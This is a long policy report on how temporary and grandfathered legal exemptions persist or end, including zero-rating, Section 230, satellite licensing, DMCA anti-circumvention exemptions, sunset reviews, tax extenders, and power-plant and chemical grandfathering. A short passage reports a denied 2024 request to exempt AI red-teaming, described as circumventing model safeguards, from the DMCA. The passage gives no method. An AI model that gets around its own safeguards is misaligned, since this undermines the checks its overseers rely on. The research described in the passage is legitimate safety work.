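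On 2 January 2025, an appeals court struck down the FCC's restored net neutrality rules. The decision may have ended 20 years of litigation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025). It changed little for zero-rating, which the federal rules had never banned outright. Bowman (2025) notes that the laws of California, Washington and Oregon still stand.

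Britain is the closest comparison with the EU because it applied the same 2015 regulation and kept it in British law after leaving. But the transition period ended in December 2020, eight months before the court's decisive rulings, so British regulators did not have to follow them. Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, clarified in a 2023 review how it would treat zero-rating. The trade site ISPreview reports that a later Ofcom review raised no significant concerns about providers' approach to net neutrality. At that time, some mobile operators still had commercial zero-rating packages, two of which were open to new customers and covered categories such as social media. The same regulation ended zero-rating in Germany but allowed it in Britain, mainly because different institutions had final authority to interpret it.

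### Where Free Basics stayed

Egypt's regulator stopped Free Basics on 30 December 2015 for reasons unrelated to net neutrality, reportedly after Facebook refused to help the government monitor its users. In Bangladesh, the operator Robi ended the service in July 2020 and brought it back in 2021.

Free Basics expanded in other countries after the Indian ban. By July 2019 it was reportedly available in 65 countries, 30 of them in Africa. The Human Rights Research Center wrote in September 2026 that it still ran in more than 55, but published no list, so the number may repeat an older count. The app is still in Google's app store. The centre also says seven countries banned the service, including Bolivia, El Salvador and Papua New Guinea. Its source appears to be a 2018 press report that Facebook had quietly withdrawn the service from several of them, which is different from a ban.

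| Place | Position before | What changed it | Time to wind down | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Operators mostly free to set prices | Regulator's ban, February 2016 | Up to 6 months | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
| EU | Case by case from 2016 | Court rulings, September 2021 | To March 2023 in Germany, May 2026 in Poland | Banned, with public-interest exceptions |
| Britain | Same regulation as the EU | No equivalent ruling | None needed | Some forms allowed |
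| California | Federal case-by-case rules until 2017 | State law, 2018 | Not applicable | Paid and selective forms banned |
| US federal law | Case by case, on and off | Repeal and court ruling | Not applicable | No net neutrality rules |
| Most Free Basics countries | Varied | Little or nothing | Not applicable | Service reportedly continues |

### What separated the reversals from the rest

How long people had relied on zero-rating affected the timetable for ending it more than whether it ended. When India banned Free Basics, the service was roughly as old there as in Zambia, Tanzania, Kenya and Ghana, where it had launched earlier. Deutsche Telekom had to stop selling StreamOn after more than five years. India needed six months to end zero-rating, while Poland let two-year contracts run out.

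Ending zero-rating also cost the operators little, because they had built no factories or networks around it and could replace it with larger data allowances. The internet providers that depended on the FCC's 1983 exemption had no similar substitute, because they based their prices on flat-rate lines.

An organised campaign clearly helped in India. Start-ups that feared being left off the free list each had a lot to lose, which gave them a motive to organise that Olson's scattered phone customers lacked. In the EU, the decisive rulings arose from disputes about roaming and shared connections, and the court went further than the questions required. A campaign may have mattered there too, but it can't be the whole explanation.

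A flat rule seems to have mattered most in ending zero-rating. India, California and the EU's court each ruled on whole classes of offers at once. Case-by-case judgement left zero-rating in place in the EU for more than five years, and in the United States that approach ended when control of the FCC changed. In India and the EU, a single body could impose the rule over opponents' objections, whereas the WTO moratorium needed every member's consent. These are only a few cases, and India also had a large software industry and a regulator with power over prices. Too little is known about the countries where Free Basics stayed to say which of these conditions they lacked.

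### AI assistants bundled with phone plans

Operators have begun to give away AI assistants in a similar way. In July 2025 Airtel, one of India's largest operators, offered its customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, the paid version of an AI search service. That October its rival Jio offered 18 months of Google's AI Pro plan, which includes the Gemini assistant, starting with young customers on its unlimited 5G plans.

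TRAI's ban does not seem to cover these offers, because it concerns the price of data, and here the customer pays the usual price for data and gets a free subscription to one service. An operator that also stopped charging for the assistant's data would break both the Indian and EU rules. Free data would make little difference for text. A 1,000-word answer is about 6 KB, so even if the surrounding traffic made it ten times larger, one gigabyte would hold more than 16,000 answers. Voice and video use far more data.

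These offers resemble Free Basics in their effect on competition. In both cases a large company reaches millions of people through an operator, hopes that some will later pay, and gains an advantage that a small rival can't easily match. Unlike Free Basics, these offers leave access to the rest of the internet unchanged. They are also not exceptions to any rule, and the companies decide when the free period ends. A regulator that wanted to stop them would probably have to use competition law and show harm case by case.

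## Liability safe harbours and copyright exceptions before and after they were changed

India and the EU ended zero-rating while it was still a sideline for mobile operators. Two American protections for internet companies have lasted much longer, and large businesses now depend on them. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. A 1998 copyright law shields them when users post infringing material. Congress gave neither protection an end date and called neither temporary, so keeping them broke no promise. They test whether a protection given to a young industry lasts after the industry has grown up.

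### What the two safe harbours protect

Section 230 was a response to two court cases about message boards. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe like a bookshop, which isn't liable for defamation in a book it knows nothing about. In 1995 a New York court ruled that its rival Prodigy could be liable as a publisher for a user's post because it moderated its boards. A company could therefore lower its legal risk by ignoring what its users wrote.

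Congress reversed the 1995 result with Section 230. Under it, nobody who runs or uses an online service counts as the publisher or speaker of information provided by somebody else, and a service that removes material in good faith keeps its protection. The protection has hardly any conditions, so a website can ignore complaints and leave a post up even after learning that it is defamatory. But Section 230 has never covered federal crimes or intellectual property, which is why copyright needed its own law.

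The 1998 safe harbour, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), covers companies that carry data, store temporary copies, host users' files or link to material elsewhere. Its conditions are much stricter. A host must promptly remove infringing material when a rights holder complains or the host otherwise learns of it. It must have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers, and it can't profit directly from infringement it has the right and ability to control. It must also register an agent to receive complaints. Perlmutter (2026), testifying to senators for the US Copyright Office, listed the directory of these agents among the tasks Congress has added to the office's work.

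Supporters of both laws argued that a young industry needed protection. Congress wrote into Section 230 that the internet had flourished "with a minimum of government regulation", and a Senate committee argued in 1998 that companies might hesitate to invest in faster networks without knowing what they could be sued for. The young-industry argument plainly no longer holds, since some of the protected companies are now among the largest in the world. Another argument was that no company can check millions of posts before they appear, so one that risked a lawsuit over each of them would delete anything doubtful. This argument has become stronger as the volume of posts has grown, though the largest companies can also afford far more checking than anyone could in 1996.

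The EU's 2019 copyright directive kept the young-industry argument only for new, small firms. It took the ordinary safe harbour away from large sites that share users' uploads, but left lighter duties for services less than three years old with a turnover below €10 million. A firm loses the exception when it gets older or larger, however the industry develops. In the United States, the Copyright Office concluded in 2020 that the 1998 law's balance had tilted against rights holders, but Congress has not rewritten it.

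### The sex-trafficking carve-out of 2018

Congress has narrowed Section 230 substantially only once. The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) became law on 11 April 2018, after passing the House by 388 votes to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2. The law removed Section 230's protection against certain state prosecutions and against civil suits by trafficking victims. It also created a new federal crime of running a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

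These majorities suggest that Section 230 was less entrenched than its age would imply. The main trade group for large internet companies had opposed an early version of the bill but endorsed a revised one in November 2017. The industry's support probably made the change much easier, and it is hard to say whether Congress would have acted without it.

Federal authorities seized Backpage, FOSTA's main target and the largest American site for buying and selling sex, on 6 April 2018, five days before the law took effect. They used older criminal laws, which Section 230 had never blocked.

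Congress ordered an audit of the new law, and GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) found little use of it. The Justice Department had brought at least 11 criminal cases against people who ran such sites between 2014 and 2020, but only one, in June 2020, used the new crime FOSTA created. By March 2021 no court had ordered compensation for victims under that part of the law, and a judge had dismissed the only civil claim. Officials told GAO that the law was still new and that older statutes worked well. Its heavier sentence, up to 25 years in prison for the aggravated form of the crime, would be one reason to use it. In Filter's *Federal Watchdog*, a GAO director said that three years might be too soon to conclude, as critics had, that FOSTA was useless.

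GAO also found that many operators had moved their sites overseas and that buyers and sellers had scattered across other platforms, which made it harder for investigators to gather evidence. The New Republic took this as support for sex workers' warnings that the law would push their advertisements to the margins. The law may well have done so, but it and the seizure came within a week of each other, and GAO attributes the changes to both. Craigslist offers clearer evidence of the law's own effect. In March 2018, after Congress passed the bill, it closed its entire personals section, including the ads for people looking for a date, and blamed the legal risk.

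The audit barely covers the carve-out from Section 230, because Congress asked GAO about the new crime and the damages attached to it. Victims who sue under the older trafficking law rely on the carve-out, which courts have since read narrowly. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in a case against Reddit that victims must show that the website's own conduct broke the trafficking law. *FOSTA in Legal Context* (2021), a law-review article, has separate sections on the state of mind the new crime requires, the phrase "promote or facilitate", and what counts as prostitution. A website's lawyers would have to guess how courts will interpret all of these, and the safe choice is to close a section of the site.

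### Bills to end Section 230 on a date

Two bills in the current Congress would set an end date for Section 230, which has never had one. Representative Harriet Hageman introduced H.R. 6746 on 16 December 2025. Its only provision would end Section 230's legal force after 31 December 2026, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 6746* (2026). A day later, Senator Lindsey Graham introduced the U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) with nine colleagues, making five Republican and five Democratic sponsors. The bill would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment so that people harmed online can sue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies*.

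Neither bill has advanced past introduction. The tracker in the Free Speech Coalition's *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act* lists nothing for the House bill after that stage, and PolicyRisk's *Sunset Section 230 Act* gives the Senate bill the same status. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported in 2026 that the Senate bill had not reached the floor, although its sponsors thought a New Mexico jury's $375 million penalty against Meta marked a turning point. Both bills expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, within days of the date the House bill set for ending Section 230.

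In November 2026, some senators still hoped to attach online-safety legislation to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). Congress extended the spaceflight bar as part of another bill in 2024, but repealing Section 230 would be a far larger change to make that way.

The main argument for a sunset is that an end date would give the companies a reason to bargain. Critics of Section 230 have failed for years to agree on a replacement, partly because the companies can live with the status quo. But Congress might still fail to agree by the deadline, and the protection would then lapse for small forums as well as for Meta. Anyone who accepts the scale argument has more reason to worry about this than about a negotiated reform.

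Courts have meanwhile narrowed Section 230 without any new legislation. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that it is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon, who write for the technology blog Techdirt and firmly support Section 230, consider this a huge loss because the law's value lay in getting weak cases dismissed early. A company with a good defence may now have to pay for a longer lawsuit before it can appeal, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one.

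### Text written by an AI model

Section 230 covers information that somebody else provided, and it counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information as a provider. Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's output is an open question.

The more natural reading is that the law does not cover text a model generates. If a user asks about a neighbour and the model invents a criminal record for him, the accusation comes from the company's own system rather than a third party, so the company is at least partly responsible for creating it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard a case about YouTube's recommendations, and the two legislators who wrote the law have said they did not mean it to cover such text.

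The argument for giving chatbots Section 230's protection is that a user's prompt often determines the answer, and models learn from text that other people wrote. Section 230 protects a search engine that shows an extract from someone's website, and a chatbot that quotes the same extract does much the same thing. The difficult cases fall between quoting and writing new text, such as a summary that introduces an error. A court might protect the quotation but not the summary, so companies would face different legal risks for adjacent sentences in one answer.

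In 2023 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, both sponsors of the current Senate bill, proposed excluding generative AI from Section 230, but Congress did not pass the proposal. For anyone worried about entrenchment, this is a good time to decide whether Section 230 covers generative AI, because AI companies cannot yet claim that they built their products on a protection they were sure of having. They will be able to make that claim if courts extend the protection to them and a decade passes.

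### The satellite-television licence

Congress did make some other copyright exceptions temporary. One began in 1988, when satellite television was new. Congress gave satellite companies a compulsory licence, which let them carry distant broadcast stations for a royalty set by the government instead of getting permission from the owner of every programme. From 1998 the rate was 27 cents per station per subscriber each month.

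For the big networks, the licence applied only to "unserved households", which could not pick up their local station with an antenna. Schrader (1998) writes in *Television Satellite and Cable Retransmission of Broadcast Video Programming* that these were initially about one or two per cent of American homes with television. The licence took effect on 1 January 1989 and was due to end on 31 December 1994. Congress extended it to the end of 1999, then 2004, then 2009.

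By the late 1990s some companies were selling distant stations to people who could receive local ones. In 1998 a court ordered one of them, PrimeTime 24, to stop, which would have cut off more than 2 million subscribers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Satellite Television Extension and Localism Act of 2009* (2010). Congress responded in 1999 by letting some of these customers keep the service because they had come to rely on it, even though selling it to them had broken the licence's terms. The same law created a separate, permanent licence for carrying local stations, which eventually removed most of the need for distant ones.

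Congress responded to the 2009 deadline with several short extensions, including the *Satellite Television Extension Act of 2010*, which extended the licence by about a month. The licence still expired briefly, and Congress encouraged the companies to carry on. It then renewed the licence to the end of 2014 and backdated the new law to 27 February 2010 to protect the companies from lawsuits over the gap. Goldfarb (2013), in *How the Satellite Television Extension and Localism Act (STELA) Updated Copyright*, writes that Congress kept using end dates because market changes might upset the balance between the industries, and that it gave substantial weight to a package the industries had negotiated among themselves.

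By 2019 the case for the licence was much weaker. The House Judiciary Committee's *Satellite Television Community Protection and Promotion Act of 2019* (2019) describes a mature industry with two main companies, DISH and DirecTV, and notes that carrying local stations had become technically feasible in all 210 American television markets. DISH carried them in every market and DirecTV in 198. Reported royalties had fallen by between 85% and 99.5% since 2014. The Copyright Office wanted the licence to expire so that companies would negotiate, as Netflix and Hulu already did without one. Broadcasters and some rural groups agreed, and one congressman complained that the licence gave DirecTV a reason not to offer his constituents their local channels.

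The two companies estimated that about 870,000 of their roughly 27 million combined subscribers (about 3%) still received a station under the licence. When the committee's leaders asked how many fell into each category of eligible household, both companies refused to answer, saying the numbers were commercially sensitive.

The law signed on 20 December 2019 made the satellite television licence permanent, rather than letting it expire or extending it for another five years. For network stations, it limited the licence to recreational vehicles, commercial trucks and markets that lack at least one of the four big networks. The committee thought there might be too few vehicle and truck customers to make negotiation worthwhile, and that the markets with a missing network had no local alternative. To use the licence, a company must also offer local stations in every market, with narrow exceptions.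 Subscribers outside these groups lost eligibility by 31 May 2020, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Satellite Television Community Protection and Promotion Act of 2019*.

The Copyright Alliance (2019), a group representing copyright owners, backed this outcome even though it made an exception to its members' rights permanent. A small permanent exception was presumably better for them than a large one renewed every five years. Counting the satellite licence simply as a temporary exception that became permanent would be misleading, because most of the exception ended when the rest was made permanent.

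### Breaking digital locks

The DMCA also banned breaking the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc or the software that ties a phone to one network. Congress feared that the ban would prevent lawful uses, such as putting a film clip in a documentary, so it added some permanent exceptions and a procedure for temporary ones. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office, decides which exceptions to adopt for the next three years. The office must consult the NTIA, the telecommunications adviser that took the data companies' side in 1988.

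Each exception lapses unless the Librarian adopts it again, and for years supporters had to prove their case from scratch every time. For example, the Librarian first allowed people to unlock their phones in 2006 and again in 2010. In October 2012 the Copyright Office found that the record no longer justified the exception, mainly because buyers could already find plenty of unlocked phones. The Librarian therefore permitted unlocking only for phones bought before 26 January 2013.

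More than 114,000 people signed a petition to the White House, which sided with them. On 1 August 2014, after about 18 months, Congress restored the 2010 exception by statute but did not make it permanent, so it went back into the three-year cycle. Few exceptions could have been rescued this way, because most matter to far fewer people than one covering phones, which nearly everybody owns. For example, hardly anybody needs to bypass the lock on a discontinued video game.

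The office simplified renewals in the round that ended in 2018. Someone who wants to keep an exception now files a short petition stating that the need continues, and the office relies on the evidence from earlier rounds unless an opponent raises a meaningful objection. Anyone who wants to widen an exception, or even change its wording, must still file a new petition and make the full case, with evidence.

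Renewal has since become close to automatic. In its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the U.S. Copyright Office recommended renewing every exception for which somebody had filed a petition. The only exception without a petition, which let people with physical disabilities use alternative video game controllers, was not renewed. In the same document the office urged Congress to create a permanent exception for accessibility, so it evidently still saw a need. The number of exceptions has grown from two in 2000 to more than two dozen, partly because renewal is easier and partly because cars, tractors and ovens now run on locked software.

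The next exceptions will run from October 2027. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports 43 renewal petitions, and on 28 October 2026 the office said it intended to recommend readopting every existing exception except the one for repairing medical devices. The Librarian first adopted that exception in 2021, as DOTmed notes. Opponents objected strongly enough that its supporters must argue for it again as if it were new, starting with written evidence due on 7 December.

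### The request for AI safety research

In 2024, researchers asked for an exception to test whether AI systems are trustworthy, for example by getting around a model's safeguards to see whether it produces biased or harmful output. Outside researchers who do this worry that AI companies will close their accounts or sue them. The NTIA supported the request and wanted an exception modelled on the existing one for security research.

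The Copyright Office recommended against the proposed exemption for AI security research, and the Librarian of Congress agreed. The researchers' problems came from "third-party control of online platforms" rather than the ban on breaking digital locks, according to the passage quoted in Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. A company can suspend a researcher's account regardless of what copyright law permits. An official told IPWatchdog that the office was not judging the research and had found only that it fell outside the ban (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

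If the ban does not cover what the researchers do, they need no exception from it, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law welcomed the clarification in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. An exception would also have needed renewing every three years, while the finding that the ban does not apply has no expiry date. But the finding does not protect researchers from account bans, breach-of-contract claims or other anti-hacking laws. That protection would require a statute or a promise from the companies.

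### Who has to prove what

An end date determines who must act to keep or end an exception, but not what evidence they must provide. The satellite licence and the digital-locks exceptions both expired by default, but the burden of proof for renewing them differed. The satellite companies withheld figures that Congress had asked for and still kept part of their licence. Before 2018, a petitioner in the digital-locks process who withheld evidence would almost certainly have lost the whole exception.

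A heavy burden on beneficiaries should weed out exceptions that nobody needs, but it also weeds out ones whose beneficiaries are scattered, poor or busy. Phone owners lost their exception because the evidence for it was thin. Disabled players lost theirs over a missing form, which reflected how organised they were more than whether they needed the exception. By Olson's logic, a process meant to stop concentrated interests from keeping their privileges can be harder on everyone else, because concentrated interests have lawyers to meet its deadlines.

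The 2018 reform requires an exception's opponents to act first, which works well for exceptions used by librarians, teachers and people repairing their own tractors. It would have worked badly for the satellite licence, because only DISH and DirecTV knew how many customers depended on it. The burden of proof should fall on whoever holds the evidence, so when a few companies benefit from an exception and have the data on its effects, they should have to produce the data or lose the exception. Renewal should be the default until someone shows harm if the beneficiaries are thousands of people with no records. Medical-device repair will test the limits of that default, because a manufacturer that can afford to object every three years can make hospitals and repair firms prove their case each time.

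## Counts and statistical studies of temporary and grandfathered rules

The United States has complete lists of the state agencies and federal tax breaks due to expire, and counting from these lists avoids the bias towards famous cases. State legislatures abolished about a fifth of the agencies they reviewed between 1976 and 1981. In 2015, Congress revived all 52 tax breaks that had expired the year before.

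### State agencies under sunset laws

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had some version by 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. Under such a law, an agency closes on a set date unless the legislature votes to recreate it, normally after reviewing its work. Most states began with small boards that regulated an occupation or industry, so figures on sunset reviews show how often rules survive and are only an indirect guide to how often exemptions do.

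*The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens 1982) surveyed 35 states for Common Cause, a citizens' lobby that had campaigned for sunset laws. The states had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies since 1976, and the outcome was known for about 1,130. Legislatures had abolished 18% of these, modified 38%, and recreated 44% with little or no change. Arkansas alone reviewed 225 agencies in two sessions and recreated very large numbers of them unchanged. Excluding Arkansas, legislatures abolished 21%, modified 44%, and recreated 35% with little or no change.

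Some of those abolitions only formally ended agencies that had already stopped operating. In 1980, Mississippi scheduled 16 agencies for review and found that only one was still functioning. Some renewals involved little scrutiny, as when Alabama's House voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours in 1977. Most survey respondents were officials who ran the reviews, and some of them counted agencies with minor changes as unchanged.

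States that spent more staff time on each review abolished agencies more often. Careful reviewers may find more to abolish, or states already keen to abolish agencies may pay for better reviews. Florida examined 62 regulatory laws between 1978 and 1980, repealed 13, and changed the rest. It deregulated trucking against strong opposition from the industry. In North Carolina, lawyers and doctors objected to the recommendations about their own licensing boards, and in 1981 the legislature dismissed the review staff and repealed the automatic closing date.

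Abolitions later became rarer. Daniels, in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, cites a count of 325 abolitions by January 1989. Stephens's known outcomes imply about 200 by the end of 1981, so the pace fell from roughly 40 a year to fewer than 20. The first reviews had presumably eliminated the inactive agencies, and states were also abandoning the process. Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006) reports a 2001 survey in which 32 of 45 states had tried sunset reviews and 16 of those had dropped them. South Carolina stopped in 1998 because the reviews cost far more than they brought in.

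When a government closes an agency, the agency's work often continues. The Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 603 reviews since 1977. After these reviews, Texas abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (7%) and abolished another 54 (9%) but moved or merged their functions. In 2025 it abolished its lottery commission and gave the lottery to another department. These percentages are shares of reviews, and Texas reviews many agencies more than once, so the share of agencies abolished must be higher.

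Abolishing a licence ends the restriction more clearly, because anybody can then do the job. Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state stopped licensing an occupation, two of them because of court rulings. Thornton and Timmons attribute the small number to lobbying by licence holders and the cost of reviews. Supporters of licensing tried to restore it in at least four of the eight cases. Alabama stopped licensing barbers in 1983 and started again in 2013. The count of eight is probably too low, since Florida's reviews had ended the regulation of shorthand reporters, yacht brokers and watchmakers, none of which is on the list. Texas says it eliminated 68 types of licence, registration and permit in two recent legislative sessions.

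Counts of abolished agencies also don't measure how the threat of abolition changes agencies' behavior. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, describes sunset review as a bargaining tool that gives the legislature influence over an agency's agenda. In a third of the states in Stephens's survey, agencies had fixed problems before a review.

### Tax breaks with an end date

Congress gives many tax breaks an end date and renews them in batches, known as tax extenders. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions that Expired in 2014 (“Tax Extenders”)* lists 52 that expired at the end of 2014. In December 2015, Congress revived all of them. It made 19 (37%) permanent and extended five (10%) to 2019 and 28 (54%) to the end of 2016. The permanent ones accounted for about $361 billion of the estimated $427 billion cost over ten years.

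The most expensive was the research tax credit, at $113 billion. Congress created it in 1981, extended it 16 times, mostly in packages with other tax breaks, and made it permanent after 34 years. The only gap that Congress never covered was the 12 months after it let the credit lapse in July 1995.

The 52 do not include provisions that Congress had dropped earlier, so their survival rate overstates how likely such tax breaks are to survive. *Expired and Expiring Temporary Tax Provisions (Including “Tax Extenders”)* (Sherlock 2022) lists many of the dropped provisions. The tax law of January 2013 left out at least seven that Congress had renewed before, including the incentives for ethanol, which dated from 1978. Government auditors had found that the ethanol credits duplicated a separate requirement to use renewable fuel. Congress also let most of its emergency tax measures from the 2008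 recession and the pandemic expire, though a tax break for people whose lenders had forgiven part of their mortgage continued after the housing crisis that prompted it.

Budget rules give Congress a reason to call a tax break temporary even when it expects to renew it. Official forecasts assume that temporary provisions will expire, so a short extension looks cheap. Extending bonus depreciation, which lets businesses write off equipment faster, to 2019 was estimated to cost $11 billion over ten years, compared with $224 billion for a permanent extension. Part of that gap is real, because a company that deducts a cost early cannot deduct it again later. When lawmakers make a provision temporary for accounting reasons, its renewal is weak evidence of how they treat real experiments.

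Renewals were often late as well. In February 2018, Congress extended one group of provisions for 2017 only. Sherlock (2020) reports in *Tax Provisions Expiring in 2020 (“Tax Extenders”)* that nearly all the provisions that expired at the end of 2017 were renewed retroactively in December 2019. A credit enacted after the year is over can have encouraged investment in that year only among people who had counted on Congress to renew it. The economist Rosanne Altshuler told senators in 2012 that expiry dates had been "an absolute failure in practice" as a way of forcing review.

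Congress can still repeal a tax provision it has made permanent. In 2020, after years of temporary extensions, it made a deduction for energy-efficient commercial buildings permanent, then voted in July 2025 to end it for buildings begun after June 2026. The 2025 law also made permanent three of the five provisions that had been extended to 2019. Tax breaks with steady business support tended to survive whether they were temporary or permanent, while the survival of the energy provisions depended more on which party controlled Congress.

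### Old power plants

Grandfather clauses usually have no end date, so there are no renewals to count. Researchers can instead measure their effect by how long people keep using whatever the clauses protect.

Under the US Clean Air Act of 1970, the first federal limits on sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants covered those whose construction began after 17 August 1971. Older plants had to meet only state rules, which were often looser, unless their owners modified the plants in a way that increased emissions. Lawmakers widely expected the old plants to wear out and close, but many kept running. GAO found that in 2010, units that had started operating by 1978 produced 45% of the electricity from fossil fuels but 75% of the sulphur dioxide. For each unit of electricity, they emitted about 3.6 times as much as newer ones.

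These figures show that old plants were dirty and numerous, but not that the exemption kept them open. In theory it should have, because a utility compares the cost of running an old plant for another year with the cost of replacing it, and under the exemption pollution controls raised only the cost of replacement. If the exemption lowered the share of plants retiring each year from 3% to 2%, the average remaining life would rise from about 33 years to 50.

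In 1993, Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue used data on 44 private utilities from 1969 to 1983 to compare the average age of each utility's plants with the regulatory burden it faced. They estimated that regulating new plants more strictly than old ones had raised the average age by 3.3 years, or about 25%. The extra age had no statistically significant effect on total emissions, which could mean that the effect was small or that the data were too noisy to detect it.

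The estimate could overstate the effect of regulation because of the period it covers. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the oil shock of 1973, and interest rates rose. Both would have led utilities to postpone new plants even without the Clean Air Act. If utilities in heavily regulated states also had slower growth in demand, the estimate would count some of the resulting delay as an effect of regulation.

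Another approach is to compare plants begun just before the 1971 cutoff with plants begun just after it. These plants should be similar in size and technology, so a gap in their retirement rates would point to the exemption as the cause. Because exempt plants are older, comparing the two groups at the same age means comparing them in different calendar years. A plant from 1970 might turn 45 just before a fall in gas prices, and one from 1973 just after. A narrow window around the cutoff limits this problem but leaves few plants to compare. Utilities may also have rushed to break ground before the deadline, especially those planning the dirtiest plants. Economists can check for this by looking for an unusually high number of construction starts just before the cutoff.

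Under the clause, owners risked losing the exemption if they upgraded an old plant too much. From 1999, the federal government sued utilities that it accused of disguising major upgrades as routine maintenance. Bushnell and Wolfram (2012) found that after enforcement tightened, the plants most exposed to it spent less on new equipment than other plants did, but found no clear change in emissions. The clause may therefore have discouraged some improvements without measurably increasing emissions.

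In 1990 Congress capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants. The cap covered the largest polluters from 1995 and nearly all the rest from 2000, about 30 years after the exemption began.

### Chemicals already on the market

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical. About 62,000 chemicals already in commerce were exempt from this requirement. The EPA could still restrict one of them, but it had to prove an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy.

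That standard was very hard to meet. EPA spent years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos and issued it in 1989, but a federal appeals court threw out most of it in 1991. In three decades, the agency required testing of about 200 existing chemicals and restricted five. Companies therefore had a reason to keep selling an old, untested chemical instead of developing a safer one that EPA would examine. It's hard to say how often that happened, because nobody can count the safer chemicals that companies chose not to develop.

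In 2016 Congress required EPA to review existing chemicals in order of priority and removed the "least burdensome" test. By the end of 2024, the agency had issued final restrictions on five of the first ten chemicals it chose, including the type of asbestos still in use. Companies had reported about 40,000 chemicals as active in commerce. The law requires EPA to have at least 20 high-priority evaluations under way at a time, and each can take three years or more. At that minimum pace, reviewing them all would take about 6,000 years. Most probably don't need a full evaluation, but an old chemical can stay on the market until EPA reviews it, so the 2016 law only began to end the exemption.

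### Medical devices and their descendants

American law began requiring safety reviews for medical devices in May 1976. A new device can avoid the strictest review, which normally requires clinical evidence, if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The older device may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older one, so the exemption can continue after the products of 1976 wear out. The EU AI Act's clause for existing systems is narrower because it stops protecting a system after a significant change in its design.

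Congress meant high-risk devices to face the strict review eventually, and in 1990 it told the FDA to settle the status of the older types. GAO reported in January 2009 that more than 20 high-risk types could still use the easier route, which compares a new device with one already on the market. From 2003 to 2007, the FDA considered 342 applications for high-risk devices through that route and cleared 228 (67%). It also cleared 90% of the 13,199 applications for lower-risk devices. Over the same period, it considered 217 original applications under the strict review and approved 78%.

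After the audit, the FDA asked manufacturers for safety information about the remaining types, but by April 2011 it had reached a final decision on only one. Congress simplified the procedure in 2012. The FDA then required full approval for automated defibrillators in 2015, for metal-on-metal total hip replacements in 2016, and for some uses of electroconvulsive therapy devices in 2018. The hip requirement came six years after DePuy recalled its metal ASR hips, of which surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide.

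Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) found that of 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 for the most serious risks, 80 involved devices cleared by comparison and 21 involved devices that had passed the strict review. We cannot tell from these counts which route produces more dangerous products, because the FDA clears many times more devices by comparison than it approves through strict review. A fair test would compare similar devices that took different routes, which is difficult because the FDA assigns the routes partly by risk.

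### The defence of grandfathering

Making a plant built under old rules meet a new standard may cost far more than designing a new plant to that standard, for the same benefit. The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in 2008 that exempting past investments can be efficient for this reason, apart from fairness to people who followed the law at the time.

Suppose that adding pollution controls to an old plant costs $30 million and prevents $4 million of harm a year. If the plant will close in five years anyway, the controls prevent only $20 million of harm and are not worth buying. But if an exemption makes the old plant cheap enough, compared with a new one, that its owner runs it for another 15 years, the controls would have prevented $60 million of harm and been worth buying. An exemption that makes sense given the plant's expected life can therefore turn out to be a mistake because it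 extends that life. Limiting the exemption to the original expected life would avoid most of this problem.

Louis Kaplow replied in 1986 that investors should bear the risk of changes in the law, as they do with changes in the market. If they expect an exemption, they have less reason to prepare for rules they can foresee, and some will hurry to build under the old ones.

Grandfather clauses also make laws easier to pass, since existing firms have less to lose. Alabama's 2013 law, for example, let working barbers keep their jobs without the new training. But exempt firms may then have a reason to defend both the rule and their exemption, because the rule burdens their future competitors and not them.

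Congress handled the same problem differently in the 1990 sulphur cap. It gave owners of old plants free, tradable permits based on past fuel use, and owners kept receiving them even if they closed the plant. This compensated them for their earlier investment without giving them a reason to keep the plant running. It is the best answer to the objection that removing an exemption is unfair, but it works only where regulators can measure what a permit covers.

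The remaining argument for grandfathering is that it avoids disruption, and this argument is strongest where people depend on the old product. Withdrawing 62,000 chemicals until EPA had reviewed them would have stopped much of American manufacturing. In 1976, Congress could hardly have avoided letting them stay on sale during the reviews, but it could have set a timetable for those reviews.

### How common permanence is

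Nobody has counted how often exceptions for new technologies become permanent. The nearest evidence suggests that a legislature facing an expiry date usually renews, but often changes what it renews. In the first years of sunset review, legislatures kept about four in five agencies, and outside Arkansas they changed more of those than they left unchanged. Congress renewed temporary tax breaks even more often, partly because it voted on them in bundles. It made just over a third of the tax breaks that expired in 2014 permanent the following year, and has since repealed at least one of the permanent ones.

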